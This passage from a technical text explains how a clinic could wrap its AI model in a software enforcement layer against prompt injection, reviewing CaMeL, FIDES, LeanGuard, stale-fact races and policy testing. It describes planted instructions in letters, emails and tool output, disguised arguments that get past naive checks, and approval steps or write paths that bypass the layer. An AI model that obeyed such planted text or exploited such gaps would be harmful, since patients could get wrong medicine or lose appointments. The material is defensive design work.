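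Simple rules are easier to check for such mistakes. Ray proves that if a rule language is rich enough, no program can always determine whether a rule would ever block anything. This check is possible for a restricted language that covers caps, quotas and revocation, so the clinic has a reason to prefer several short rules to one elaborate rule. Under Schneider's theory, the clinic can combine these rules freely, since an action goes ahead only if every rule allows it.

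Some defences against prompt injection have the agent's own model write the policy that software then enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested such defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Three of the defences let attacks through on 14, 13 and 11 of the models, respectively. Model S, with 8 billion parameters, is in the same size range as most of the models tested. If the clinic's staff write the policy themselves, it won't get worse when they choose the smaller model.

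CapLite derives the policy from the tool descriptions. It allows a change only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the change affects. The request can supply these trusted facts because it is the one text that an attacker's letter can't alter. But patients usually write something like "cancel Thursday" rather than "cancel appointment 4471", so the clinic would need another trusted way to find the appointment number.

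### Sorting the clinic's hazards

The table applies the four questions to the requirements that follow from the clinic's hazards.

| Hazard | Requirement | Facts needed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: acting on another patient's record | Change an appointment only if it belongs to the signed-in patient | Patient numbers from the diary and the sign-in record | Enforced |
| H2: requesting more medicine than authorised | Request only medicines on the current list, up to the authorised quantity for the period | Prescription record, earlier requests, the clinic's clock | Enforced |
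| H3: failing to escalate an emergency | Send no model-written reply to a message with a listed symptom word until the message is in the nurse's queue | Message text, word list, state of the queue | Enforced |
| H3 | Recognise an emergency described in other words | None that software can look up | Measured |
| H3 | A nurse reads the message in time | Time of arrival and of reading | Depends on staff; software can only report delays |
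| H4: a false statement sent to a patient | Confirm a booking only if the diary contains it | Diary | Enforced, after a redesign |
| H4 | Make no false statement in free text | None that software can look up for every statement | Measured |

H1 passes all four questions. H2 does too, because it works like Ray's spending cap but limits tablets instead of pounds. If a patient may have 56 tablets every 28 days (illustrative), the layer allows the first request for 56. It blocks a second request after a timeout, because that would bring the total to 112. It also blocks a request for double the quantity if the model makes one in response to a letter. The layer has to count each request when it sends it, because a timeout doesn't show whether the pharmacy system received the request.

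H3 is mostly about meaning, but the word list covers part of it. When a message contains "chest pain" or another listed phrase, ordinary software sends a fixed text with the emergency number and puts the message in the nurse's queue. It holds back any reply from the model until the message is queued. Software can enforce this rule because a violation happens at a definite moment, when a model-written reply goes out before the message is queued.

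A word list is a crude guard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss a similar one, the automatic emergency brake in a car. Its simple sensor and rule allow strong assurance within a narrow range of situations, but it does nothing outside that range. It can also brake unnecessarily, or so hard that the car behind runs into it. The clinic's list would likewise send "My chest pain clinic letter hasn't come" to the nurse unnecessarily and miss "a weight on the ribs".

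Suppose the list catches 70 of the 100 emergencies in a month, along with 600 of the other 9,900 messages (illustrative figures). The nurse then gets 670 messages, about 22 a day, and roughly one in ten is an emergency. The false alarms are a separate hazard if they lead her to skim the queue, because she could then miss an emergency that the list caught.

The benefit of the word list is also hard to estimate, because the indirect descriptions it misses are probably the ones that a small model misreads. At the illustrative error rate given earlier, Model S mishandles three emergencies a month. If these errors were spread evenly, the list would catch 70 per cent of them and leave 0.9. If all three fall among the 30 emergencies without a listed word, the list prevents none of them. The clinic should therefore test both models separately on emergencies that contain no listed word, and should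 not multiply the list's miss rate by the model's as if the two were independent.

The list is also not a stricter version of the original requirement, because a stricter rule would cover every case that the original covers, and the list does not. Sending all 10,000 messages to a nurse would cover them all, but would leave the assistant with little to do.

For H4, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model that always obeys the attacker was placed behind checks that allowed only what the user's task required. The attacker still succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes, through permitted actions with bad content, such as a false report or an email with a link to a fraudulent site. The paper concludes that further checks on the details of tool calls cannot reduce this success rate.

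The average harm score was only 0.69 out of 10. That figure can't be applied to the clinic, because severity was rated by tool and not by content, so a false report scored the same 3 as any other written file. A message telling a patient to take four tablets instead of one might be the most dangerous thing the assistant can produce, and the assistant sends it through the same channel as an answer about parking.

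### Redesigning the product

A requirement that fails one of the questions may pass after a change to the product. The clinic could make several such changes, but each would take something away from patients or staff.

Fixed templates suit statements that software can fill in from the clinic's records. The booking software, not the model, writes "You are booked for Tuesday at 10.20", taking the day and time from the diary after the booking has succeeded. The model could still write "you're all set for Tuesday" without having called the booking tool. Preventing this would require restricting the model to a menu of fixed replies whenever a patient asks about a booking, and recognising those questions again depends on interpreting meaning. A simpler option is to list the patient's appointments from the diary in a panel under every reply, which wouldn't prevent a false statement but would show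 the correct information next to it. For doses, the software can quote the prescription record's instructions word for word, so that the model chooses which entry to show but cannot change it. Limiting the model to fixed replies for every question would stop it from telling a patient, for example, whether her wheelchair will fit in the lift.

The software can let the patient choose instead of relying on the model's interpretation. When a patient writes "cancel Thursday" and has two appointments that day, the software can show both with a button beside each, and take the appointment number from the button the patient taps. Software can check that the tap took place, but it couldn't check that the model had interpreted "Thursday" correctly. This adds a step for the patient, which will be hardest for those who have trouble with screens.

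Another option is to have the model write drafts and staff send them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) rates creating a draft as medium risk and sending an email as high risk, with four times the penalty, because a sent email can't be taken back. With drafts, the layer checks whether a staff member approved the message instead of what the message means. It can guarantee that nothing goes out without approval, but not that the staff member read it carefully. As an illustration, at two minutes a message, reviewing all 10,000 messages a month would take 333 hours, or about two full-time employees. The clinic could require drafts only in conversations where the model has opened the prescription record. Software can enforce this rule because it has the same form as Schneider's ban on sending after a file has been read. If 400 conversations a month qualified,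 with one reply each, the review would take about 13 hours. However, a message containing a dose that the model invented without opening the record would still be sent without review.

The clinic can also give the model fewer tools. Iyer and Suresh Babu use the example of an agent that summarises an email and doesn't need a tool for sending one. Their system withholds each risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source has recorded the authorisation. The clinic could withhold the prescription tool until the patient presses a "repeat prescription" button, so that the model couldn't use it in response to a line hidden in a letter about an appointment. This protection depends on where the authorisation comes from, and it failed when Iyer and Suresh Babu let injected text forge the authorisation. Withholding a tool also doesn't prevent wrong details in an authorised call, so the clinic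 would still need the check on quantities.

Published tests suggest that enforcement itself does little to reduce an agent's usefulness. In the three benchmarks of Hong and colleagues, agents broke the enforceable requirements in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks when the rules were only in the model's instructions. Enforcing the rules in software removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. One explanation they offer is that when the software refuses an action, the model gets clear feedback and can try something permitted. Iyer and Suresh Babu also report that, on a benchmark they built themselves, their agents still completed tasks that needed authorisation.

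In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, 98 per cent of benign tasks were completed behind the strictest layer, compared with 100 per cent with no defence. The rate fell to 93 per cent when they added two defences that rely on models. These figures depend on their assumption that legitimate actions the policy's writers had not foreseen would arise 5 per cent of the time. Real patients at the clinic may need such actions more often, especially in the first weeks.

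None of these results measures how much usefulness is lost in the redesigns. If the clinic removes the assistant's ability to answer free-form questions about medicines and then tests it only on the remaining tasks, benign completion will look as good as before. The clinic should test every version on the tasks that patients brought to the original design. Two measures from Iyer and Suresh Babu would also help: how often the tool needed next was available to the model, and how many legitimate tasks failed because it never became available.

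The clinic adopts the appointment buttons, the diary panel, the quoted doses and the prescription button, since each delays patients by a few seconds at most. It leaves drafts out for now. Whether it needs them depends on how often Model S and Model L misstate a dose in free text, and the clinic must test both to find out.

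## Building the checks that do not depend on the model

The clinic's buttons and panels supply facts that the model cannot alter, and the enforcement layer needs a way to apply rules to those facts. Security engineers call such a layer a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the classic conditions for one: every request must pass through it, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and the trusted part of the system should stay small, because the guarantee depends on all of that part working correctly.

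At the clinic, the trusted part includes the layer and its policy, the sign-in system, the clock, the diary and the prescription record. The passwords for the diary and the prescription system must stay in the trusted part too, because a tool call could bypass the layer if the program that runs the model held them.

### From an allow-list to permissions for one task

The simplest check is an allow-list of tools. The clinic's list contains the assistant's four tools, and the layer blocks calls to any other, such as a tool for sending email. The list can't stop the assistant from cancelling another patient's appointment, because the cancellation tool is on it.

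The layer can also check the arguments, which are the details inside a call, such as the appointment number. A hardened check converts each argument to a single standard form before comparing it with a list or pattern, and refuses anything it cannot convert. A naive check compares the argument as the model wrote it. Many systems accept several ways of writing the same value, so a forbidden value can pass the naive check and still take effect. For the clinic, an appointment number has to be a whole number that exists in the diary, and the layer shouldn't guess what a malformed one meant. The layer should send the diary the standard form instead of the model's original text, in case the two programs read that text differently.

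A well-formed call may still have nothing to do with what the user asked for. An agent that obeys a planted instruction uses the user's authority for somebody else's purpose, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Limiting permissions to the current task leaves the agent less authority to misuse. If a patient asks to cancel Thursday's appointment, the layer permits only that cancellation, and the permission expires when the task ends.

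Aljumaily and colleagues built these designs as working code and compared them. Their test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read data such as emails and web pages, and the other seven change something, for example by sending an email or adjusting industrial equipment. In each task, the agent reads data that contains a planted instruction, and the attack either adds a tool call or alters one that the agent was about to make. A separate program judges the outcome by comparing the actions that took effect with what the user's request authorised. It uses no input from the defence under test, so a defence cannot pass by reporting that it worked.

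The comparison used 33 attack variants that succeed when nothing stops them.

| Design | What it checks | Variants it would admit |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The name of the tool | 27 of 33 |
| Naive argument checks | The tool and its arguments | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened argument checks | The same, with code that withstands disguised values | 6 of 33 |
| Task permissions | Whether this task needs this action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 of 33 |

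The last figure overstates how well the strictest design works. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that this design uses the same list of authorised actions as the judge, so the two were bound to agree on most attacks. The fall from 18 to 6 is more informative because it comes from better code for the same kind of check.

A test using only simulated attackers who never varied the arguments would have missed that improvement, because the naive and hardened checks did equally well against them. Attackers who tried variants, with up to 25 attempts each, got past the naive checks in 85 per cent of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31 per cent. If the clinic tests its layer only with a fixed list of bad calls, it won't learn whether its checks are naive or hardened. The figures don't predict how often an attack on the clinic would succeed, since the researchers wrote the tasks and did not weight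 them by how common they are.

### Forced output formats

Some checks can start while the model is still writing. A model produces its output one token at a time, and the software that runs it can rule out every token that would break a given format, a technique called constrained decoding. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that this technique can also restrict a model to names that exist at that moment. The clinic could use it to limit the model to the signed-in patient's own appointment numbers.

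A valid format guarantees that other software can read the call and that each field holds a permitted type of value, but the value may still be wrong. If a patient has two appointments on Thursday, both appointment numbers are valid, and the model can pick the wrong one. If the format has no option for "none of these", the model has to choose an appointment even when the patient meant something else. A free-text field can hold anything, including a wrong dose or an instruction from an attacker.

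A format check may catch only a small share of bad calls. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested an enforcement layer of the same name on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The layer stopped 1,702 calls. Only 17 had arguments in the wrong format, while 572 lacked authorisation, usually because the customer had not confirmed the change or the record belonged to someone else.

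At the clinic, the guarantee also depends on who runs the model. The clinic controls the software that would apply the format to Model S, but the supplier controls it for Model L, so the layer has to check the format again when the call arrives.

### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

Limiting permissions to one task requires a trusted record of the task that an attached letter cannot change. Databases had a similar problem, because text that users typed into forms could become part of a command. Programmers solved it with prepared statements, which fix the command first and then supply the user's text separately as data. Language models do not separate commands from data in this way internally.

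CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) builds the separation outside the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes it as a refinement of Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program that completes the task, and never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program. It tags each value with its source and who may access it, and checks a policy before every tool call (Tallam and Miller, *Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

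In an example adapted from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the emails about the project, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to the manager's address in the user's contacts.
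2. The software fetches the emails and tags their text as untrusted. The planning model doesn't see the text, so the planted line cannot change the program.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails. Suppose the planted line fools it completely. It has no tool for forwarding messages, so it can only return a bad summary. The software tags the summary as untrusted too, because it comes from the emails.
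4. Before sending, the software applies the policy for the email tool. The recipient comes from the user's contacts, which the policy trusts. If the policy lets untrusted text go to a trusted recipient, the manager receives the summary. Nothing goes to the outside address, because no step in the program sends anything there.

The manager might still receive a false summary, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions and recipients but can't establish that the text is true.

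Suppose the user had instead asked for the summary to go "to the address the builder gives in his email". The recipient's address would then come from untrusted data and keep its tag through every step. The policy could block the email or require the user to approve the address, but it cannot distinguish the builder's real address from one that an attacker inserted.

A strict policy makes the assistant less useful. Tallam and Miller describe a default that refuses any call with an argument derived from untrusted data, which would stop even the summary to the manager. Published figures for the loss of usefulness differ. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller give 67 per cent for CaMeL, though they cite a different publication for it. Garby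 and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks halved the share of the benchmark's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. A product owner would have to measure the loss with their own policies and tasks.

CaMeL also trusts the user's own message. If a patient at the clinic pasted a letter into the message box, any instruction planted in the letter would become part of the trusted request. A patient might also ask for more medicine than a doctor authorised, and separating his message from the letter doesn't help because the excessive request is his own.

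Garby and colleagues found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Information can escape through steps that a program skips, and through the untracked software that reruns a program after a refusal. These gaps matter less for H1 and H2, which concern unwanted actions, than they would for a product that handles secrets and can send messages to outsiders.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents that tracks every value. Its developers used a computer to check a proof that changing the secret inputs doesn't change how likely each public output is, except through whether the program finishes. The same holds for the effect of untrusted inputs on trusted outputs. A programmer can make an exception by declaring an untrusted value trusted, but only with an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. An agent the developers built in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked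 runs on the banking tasks.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time, as most agents do, instead of writing the whole program in advance. It labels each piece of data with its integrity (whether it is trusted) and its confidentiality (who may read it).

When software combines data, it also combines the labels. Text that draws on both trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted. Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if a patient and her doctor may read a letter, and the doctor and the receptionist may read a staff note, only the doctor may read text based on both.

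A model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context (the text it has received so far), because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. In an ordinary agent, this quickly makes the labels useless. After the agent reads one email from an outsider, everything it proposes is labeled untrusted, so a policy that requires trusted decisions blocks all its later actions.

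FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model. Before a tool's result enters the conversation, the software compares its label with the conversation's label. If the result is less trusted or more confidential, the software stores it and shows the model only a name, such as "read_emails_0". The model can still make a tool call to send "read_emails_0" to the manager, and the software fills in the content afterward.

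When a task depends on something in the hidden text, FIDES can send a question about it to an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may allow an action based on it. An attacker who wrote the text can still control which answer the model gives, so this is safe only where neither answer could lead to serious harm.

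FIDES can apply two policies before a tool call. The first allows an action with consequences only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted, although it can exempt some arguments, such as the body of a message. The second allows data to go only to people listed as readers on the data's label. It cannot prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an attacker can gain.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo tests. With the policy checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner in the comparison, including FIDES. The protection therefore comes from the checks, and hiding the data lets the agent do more while they are in force. The formal guarantee covers only direct copying of secrets, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something from their order. Costa and colleagues accept this because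 a stricter guarantee would in effect stop an agent that had read a secret from making any later call with a publicly visible result.

Labels help less when the next action has to depend on untrusted text, as in the request "Change my tablets as the hospital letter says." FIDES can record that the instruction came from the letter, but someone still has to decide whether the letter is genuine and whether the clinic should follow it.

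The clinic checks H1 and H2 directly against its records, since the prescription record sets the limit wherever the request came from. It therefore leaves CaMeL and FIDES out of the first version. Either would require extra model calls for each letter, and a false answer based on the letter could still reach the patient.

### Joining a call to trusted evidence

LeanGuard shows how a layer can base its decisions on records. In one example from Sankar and colleagues, a shop assistant is exchanging an item for a customer. An attacker plants a note in a tool's output, telling the assistant to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card and claiming that the customer has approved this. The assistant proposes the exchange with that card.

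LeanGuard treats the proposed call as untrusted data. Software written for the shop takes a snapshot of its records, checks the format of the arguments and looks up the facts that the rules depend on, including who owns the order, which payment methods are on the account, and whether the customer has confirmed. The planted note doesn't count as evidence, regardless of its content. The layer refuses the call because the card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed. The assistant then asks the customer, who confirms the exchange on a trusted screen, and the layer allows the corrected call.

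Besides the call and the evidence, LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier events. A rule can require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that an event has happened at least once, or that a condition has held ever since some event. For example, the clinic could require that a patient has stayed signed in since confirming a request. Rules can also set a time limit, and they can count only events about the same person or record, so that one patient's confirmation doesn't authorise a request for another.

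The history also has to include unfinished calls. LeanGuard records an admitted call before sending it to the tool, and the clinic's layer has to do the same with prescription requests. If the tool doesn't reply, the call stays in the history and still counts towards any limit, and the layer doesn't retry it automatically.

A confirmation has to come from a screen that the clinic's own software draws. If the model wrote the question, it could describe one request and send another. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the record concerned, the state of that record and the details shown to the user. The confirmation also works only once, so it can't authorise a second request or a larger quantity. The screen would also give the patient a chance to notice that the model had picked the wrong medicine from her list. She might tap "yes" without reading, though, so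 the layer still has to check the quantity.

The published tests used a separate call to a language model in place of a real screen of this kind, and Sankar and colleagues found some incorrect confirmation records when they reviewed the results. Their proof also does not cover turning an ordinary conversation into a record of consent. The clinic avoids that problem if it accepts only a tap on the screen.

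When evidence is missing, the layer should refuse. This is easy to get wrong in rules that contain "not". Suppose a rule permits a prescription request if the medicine is *not* marked for review by a doctor. If the prescription system is down and the software treats the missing mark as "no mark", the rule permits the request. LeanGuard distinguishes a fact that is false from one it could not read, and it refuses if there is an error in any relevant rule.

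### The admission formula and what the proof covers

LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A permit allows a class of actions, a requirement states a condition that must also hold, and a prohibition blocks an action outright. The layer collects the rules that apply to the proposed call and combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ (*p*₁ or *p*₂ or …) and (*r*₁ and *r*₂ and …) and not (*f*₁ or *f*₂ or …) and no error

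Here *p* stands for permits, *r* for requirements and *f* for prohibitions, and the arrow means "exactly when". At least one permit must hold, so the layer blocks any action that the policy's writers did not provide for. Every requirement must also hold, and a broad permit can't override a requirement or a prohibition.

Sankar and colleagues wrote the layer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They used a logic for statements about time and order to define what the rules mean, separately from the code that runs them. They proved the code sound, meaning that whenever it returns "allow", the call, its evidence and its history satisfy the formula under that separate definition. This holds for every policy written in their rule language. The computer checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so proof checking doesn't slow down individual calls.

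The proof rules out code that enforces a rule incorrectly. For example, it would fail if the code searched the history in the wrong direction and so could accept a confirmation that the patient had already withdrawn. But if someone typed 18 days instead of 28 into the clinic's prescription rule, the proof would still succeed and the layer would enforce the wrong limit. The guarantee also depends on the evidence matching the real records and on every call with consequences passing through the layer.

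The policies for the shop, the airline and the phone company contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model helped draft the policies and people corrected the drafts, so the policies could still contain a mistake that the proofs don't cover. The clinic needs far fewer rules. It could use the same formula in ordinary code and rely on careful review and testing instead of a proof.

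### The clinic's policy for H1 and H2

The clinic writes the following policy. The numbers are illustrative.

Permits:

1. Cancel an appointment if the patient has tapped the button for cancelling it in this session.
2. Book a free slot if the patient has tapped that slot in this session.
3. Request a repeat prescription if the patient has pressed the prescription button in this session.

Requirements:

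4. The patient number on the appointment or new booking must match that of the signed-in patient.
5. The medicine must be on the signed-in patient's current repeat list.
6. The quantity, added to everything requested for that medicine in the past 28 days, must not exceed the authorised quantity for 28 days. Requests with an unknown outcome count.
7. For a prescription, the patient must have confirmed this medicine and quantity on the trusted screen in the past ten minutes, and no earlier call may have used the confirmation.

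Prohibitions:

8. Never request a medicine that the prescription record marks for review by a doctor.
9. Never request a medicine while the outcome of an earlier request for it is unknown.

If the layer can't read a record or value that one of these rules needs, it refuses the call.

Suppose a patient's record authorises 56 tablets of the diabetes medicine metformin every 28 days, and she last requested them 30 days ago. She presses the prescription button at 9.00 and confirms a request for 56 tablets at 9.01. The model sends the call to the pharmacy's system at 9.02. The system doesn't respond, and at 9.03 the model proposes the same call again.

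| Rule | Call at 9.02 | Call at 9.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 3: prescription button | Holds | Holds |
| 5: medicine on the list | Holds | Holds |
| 6: quantity in 28 days | Holds: 0 + 56 = 56 | Fails: 56 + 56 = 112 |
| 7: confirmation | Holds | Fails: the first call used it |
| 8: marked for review | Not marked | Not marked |
| 9: outcome unknown | No open request | Blocks the call: the first request is open |
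| Records readable | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The layer makes the same decisions whether Model S or Model L writes the calls. The second call breaks three rules, which gives the clinic some protection if it got one of them wrong. If the patient confirmed again on the trusted screen, the call would satisfy rule 7, but rules 6 and 9 would still block it.

Rules 1 and 4 cover the hazard of acting on another patient's record. If the patient taps the button for appointment 4471 and the model tries to cancel 4472, no permit allows the cancellation and the layer rejects it. If 4472 belongs to someone else, the cancellation also violates rule 4.

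When a check refuses a call, it should also tell the agent which rule failed and offer a hint. In the LeanGuard tests, agents that received this information made 719 blocked calls, compared with 983 for agents that learned only that the call had not run. They also later completed 48 refused actions correctly, compared with 34 for the other agents.

Sankar and colleagues also built a search for a similar call that the policy would allow. In one example, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and the search reduces a proposed payment of 70 to 40. They ran it only on recorded refusals, and it found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 that different arguments could have fixed. The clinic shouldn't let software change the quantity in a prescription request without asking the patient to confirm the new amount.

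After the refusal at 9.03, the clinic's software sends the patient a fixed message saying that her first request went out but the pharmacy has not acknowledged it. The model doesn't write this message, because it might report that the second attempt had succeeded. The software also puts the request in the reception queue, and a staff member has to find out whether the pharmacy received it and record the outcome. Until the outcome is recorded, rule 9 will block every new request for the medicine, and the patient could run out of tablets.

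## Testing the assumptions behind those checks

The clinic's policy refuses a second request for 56 tablets whichever model proposes it. That guarantee rests on four conditions:

1. Every action that can cause harm passes through the enforcement layer.
2. The facts that the layer reads are true, and still true when the action runs.
3. The policy says what the clinic meant.
4. The model cannot alter the layer or get round it.

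If any of these conditions fails, a patient can get twice as many tablets as she should even though the layer works as designed. The safety case therefore has to list each condition as an assumption, with evidence that it holds and a way for staff to notice if it stops holding.

### Every action passes through the layer

A list of the assistant's tools doesn't show every way of changing the diary. *Metis* (2026), which describes a permission gate for agents, points out that an agent can achieve the same effect through tools with different checks, so a gate has to report which paths it covers. Suppose the clinic later adds a tool for moving appointments. Moving an appointment cancels the old one, but the rule requiring a tap before a cancellation won't apply to the new tool unless someone extends it.

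Starting from the diary and working backwards is safer. The clinic lists everything that can write to the diary: the layer, the reception screens, an overnight import and the diary supplier's support login (all invented). For each route, it records whether the model can reach or influence it. *Governed MCP* (2026) did this kind of count for a layer built into an operating system and found 59 paths from agents to the system. The layer checked 43 of them. Ten of the others needed no check, but six could reach protected resources. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that the layer covered every path, and the author withdrew that claim because of the new count.

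Free text can also be a path if other software acts on it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, treats a comment field as harmless only if nothing downstream interprets it, because a comment can trigger a bot or a command. If the clinic's booking tool had a "reason for visit" field that the reminder service copied into text messages, the model's words would reach patients by a route the layer doesn't check.

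A tool may also do more than its description covers. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) collected evidence about tools at four levels: the description, requests to the operating system, effects in a mock run, and source code. They tested 16 tools, half of them malicious versions with unchanged descriptions. Their rules classified 88 per cent of the tools correctly using the first three kinds of evidence. Reading the source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led the rules to block more harmless tools. The sample is tiny, but the same four levels would suit the clinic's cancellation tool. For instance, a mock run might show that the diary immediately offers a cancelled slot to the next patient on the waiting list, which would make a wrong cancellation hard to undo.

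Many teams build their assistant on an agent framework, a ready-made program that passes messages between model and tools, and rely on its approval step. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks with small programs that involve no model. Five offer approval before an action, but in all five, a second action from the same step could go ahead while the first waited for a person's decision, so rejecting the plan came too late to stop the second action. Some frameworks also let an action finish after reporting a timeout, which gives the clinic another reason to count requests with an unknown outcome.

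When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, this leak occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which a model proposed the actions in parallel. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the leak did not appear. A clinic that tested its approval step only with such a model would find nothing wrong, but the leak could appear as soon as the clinic switched to a model that works in parallel. Khan is an independent researcher who also distributes a fix, but others can rerun the tests without access to any model. The clinic avoids the problem by having the layer check for a separate tap or confirmation for each call.

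Two tests give direct evidence that nothing bypasses the layer. In the first, a tester uses the machine that talks to the model and tries to open the diary and the prescription system directly, with every password stored on that machine. Every attempt should fail. The second test runs each night and compares the diary's own log of changes made through the assistant's account with the layer's log of allowed calls. If, for example, the diary shows 412 changes and the layer allowed 411, one change bypassed the layer, and staff have to find it.

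### The facts are still true when the action runs

Someone else may change a fact after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 benchmark tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged 56 of them open to this problem. Combining two calls into one operation cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one test environment. A shorter gap makes such a change less likely but does not rule it out.

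Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well different checks prevent unsafe writes. They took 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, and had a second program change the database while the agent's action was pending. When they forced the change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5 per cent of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2 per cent. When the database tested the condition and made the write in a single step, there were no unsafe writes among the hazards that the check covered.

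Many systems give each record a version number and refuse to write if the number has changed. In the database tests, this check refused 80 per cent of the actions that were still safe after an unrelated change. At the clinic, a receptionist could block a patient's prescription request by correcting a phone number. A check of the specific facts, such as whether the medicine is still on the list, refused none of the safe actions.

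The version number must come from the software's own record of what it read. When Zheng and colleagues instead used the number that the model had written into its proposal, 4.9 per cent of decisions across three models ended in an unsafe write. With the software's number, none did. The rate with the model's number was 14.7 per cent for Phi-4-mini, which often wrote the wrong number, and at most 1.1 per cent for the Qwen and Gemma models. So if a check takes even one fact from the model, the software no longer enforces the property, and the safety case has to rely on a measured failure rate that changes with the model.

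The clinic's layer should lock the patient's prescription entry, check the rules, record the new request and then release the entry. If a doctor changes the prescription at the same moment, the change is either made before the check or has to wait until the layer has recorded the request. This requires both the layer and the doctor's software to use the lock. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, a check for new uses of a file failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding one during the check, and in none once both programs used the same lock.

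If the prescription system offers no lock, the clinic has to estimate how often a doctor's change would slip through the remaining gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the clinic gets 300 repeat requests a month and that a doctor changes each patient's prescription once a month. If the layer relied on what it had read when the patient confirmed, ten minutes before sending, it would miss a change about once every 14 months. If it read the record again half a second before sending, it would miss one about once every 1,400 years. These estimates are too optimistic because they assume that doctors' changes are unrelated to patients' requests, when a patient may well open the assistant just after her doctor has phoned about her tablets.

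The layer cannot control a change that arrives after the request has gone to the pharmacy. The clinic's software can only alert staff, who then have to phone the pharmacy.

In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tied each approval to the exact action and the facts that justified it, then checked that both still matched at execution. In a synthetic test, this blocked all 4,403 actions that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Checking only at approval let all 4,403 invalid actions through. An earlier version refused valid actions because the system had reissued an approval under a new internal number. The clinic should therefore compare the patient, medicine and quantity, and ignore identifiers that can change without changing the meaning.

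Shu's method did much worse on a broader set of 2,560 attacks written by someone else. It let through 25 per cent of them, mostly because those attacks depended on facts that the method did not represent. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness when they added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval. The check inside the write let all five through in every trial.

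To see whether stale facts are causing errors, the layer can log each value it reads and the time. A nightly program then compares each logged value with what the prescription record contained when the request went out. This check will not catch a record that was wrong all along, such as an allowance that a doctor entered for the wrong patient, so a pharmacist should also compare a sample of records with the doctors' notes.

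### The policy says what the clinic meant

The clinic's tablet limit applies separately to each medicine on a patient's list. If a hospital letter leads someone to add metformin under a brand name while the generic name is still listed, the patient can request 56 tablets of each. The layer would allow both requests, and its log would show nothing unusual.

Translating a requirement into a formal rule can also introduce smaller errors. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model asked to let developers read project files. Its rule might cover every resource whose name begins with "project-", when the intended ones all begin with "project-data/". The paper notes that people make such mistakes too. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that policies a language model writes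 from a single prompt also tend to leave out prohibitions and conditions. If the clinic's staff ask a model for a first draft, those are the parts to check most closely.

Passing a set of tests is weak evidence unless someone has checked that the tests can catch errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors in correct policies, and five automatic tests caught only 9.2 per cent of the errors. The clinic can run the same experiment on its nine rules by deleting each rule and altering each number in turn, and checking after each change whether any test fails.

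Overlapping rules make this harder. The repeated request at 9.03 broke three rules, so if someone deleted the rule against making a request while an earlier one's outcome is unknown, the other two would still block the call and the test would still pass. Zheng and colleagues found that removing one clause from a check caused no leaks, because a second clause caught the same cases, but removing both clauses did.

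The clinic needs a test case in which only the missing rule would block the call. For example, a patient with an allowance of 56 tablets requests 14, the pharmacy doesn't answer, and she confirms a new request for another 14. The total of 28 is within the limit and the confirmation is fresh, so only a rule against new requests while an earlier one is open would stop the call.

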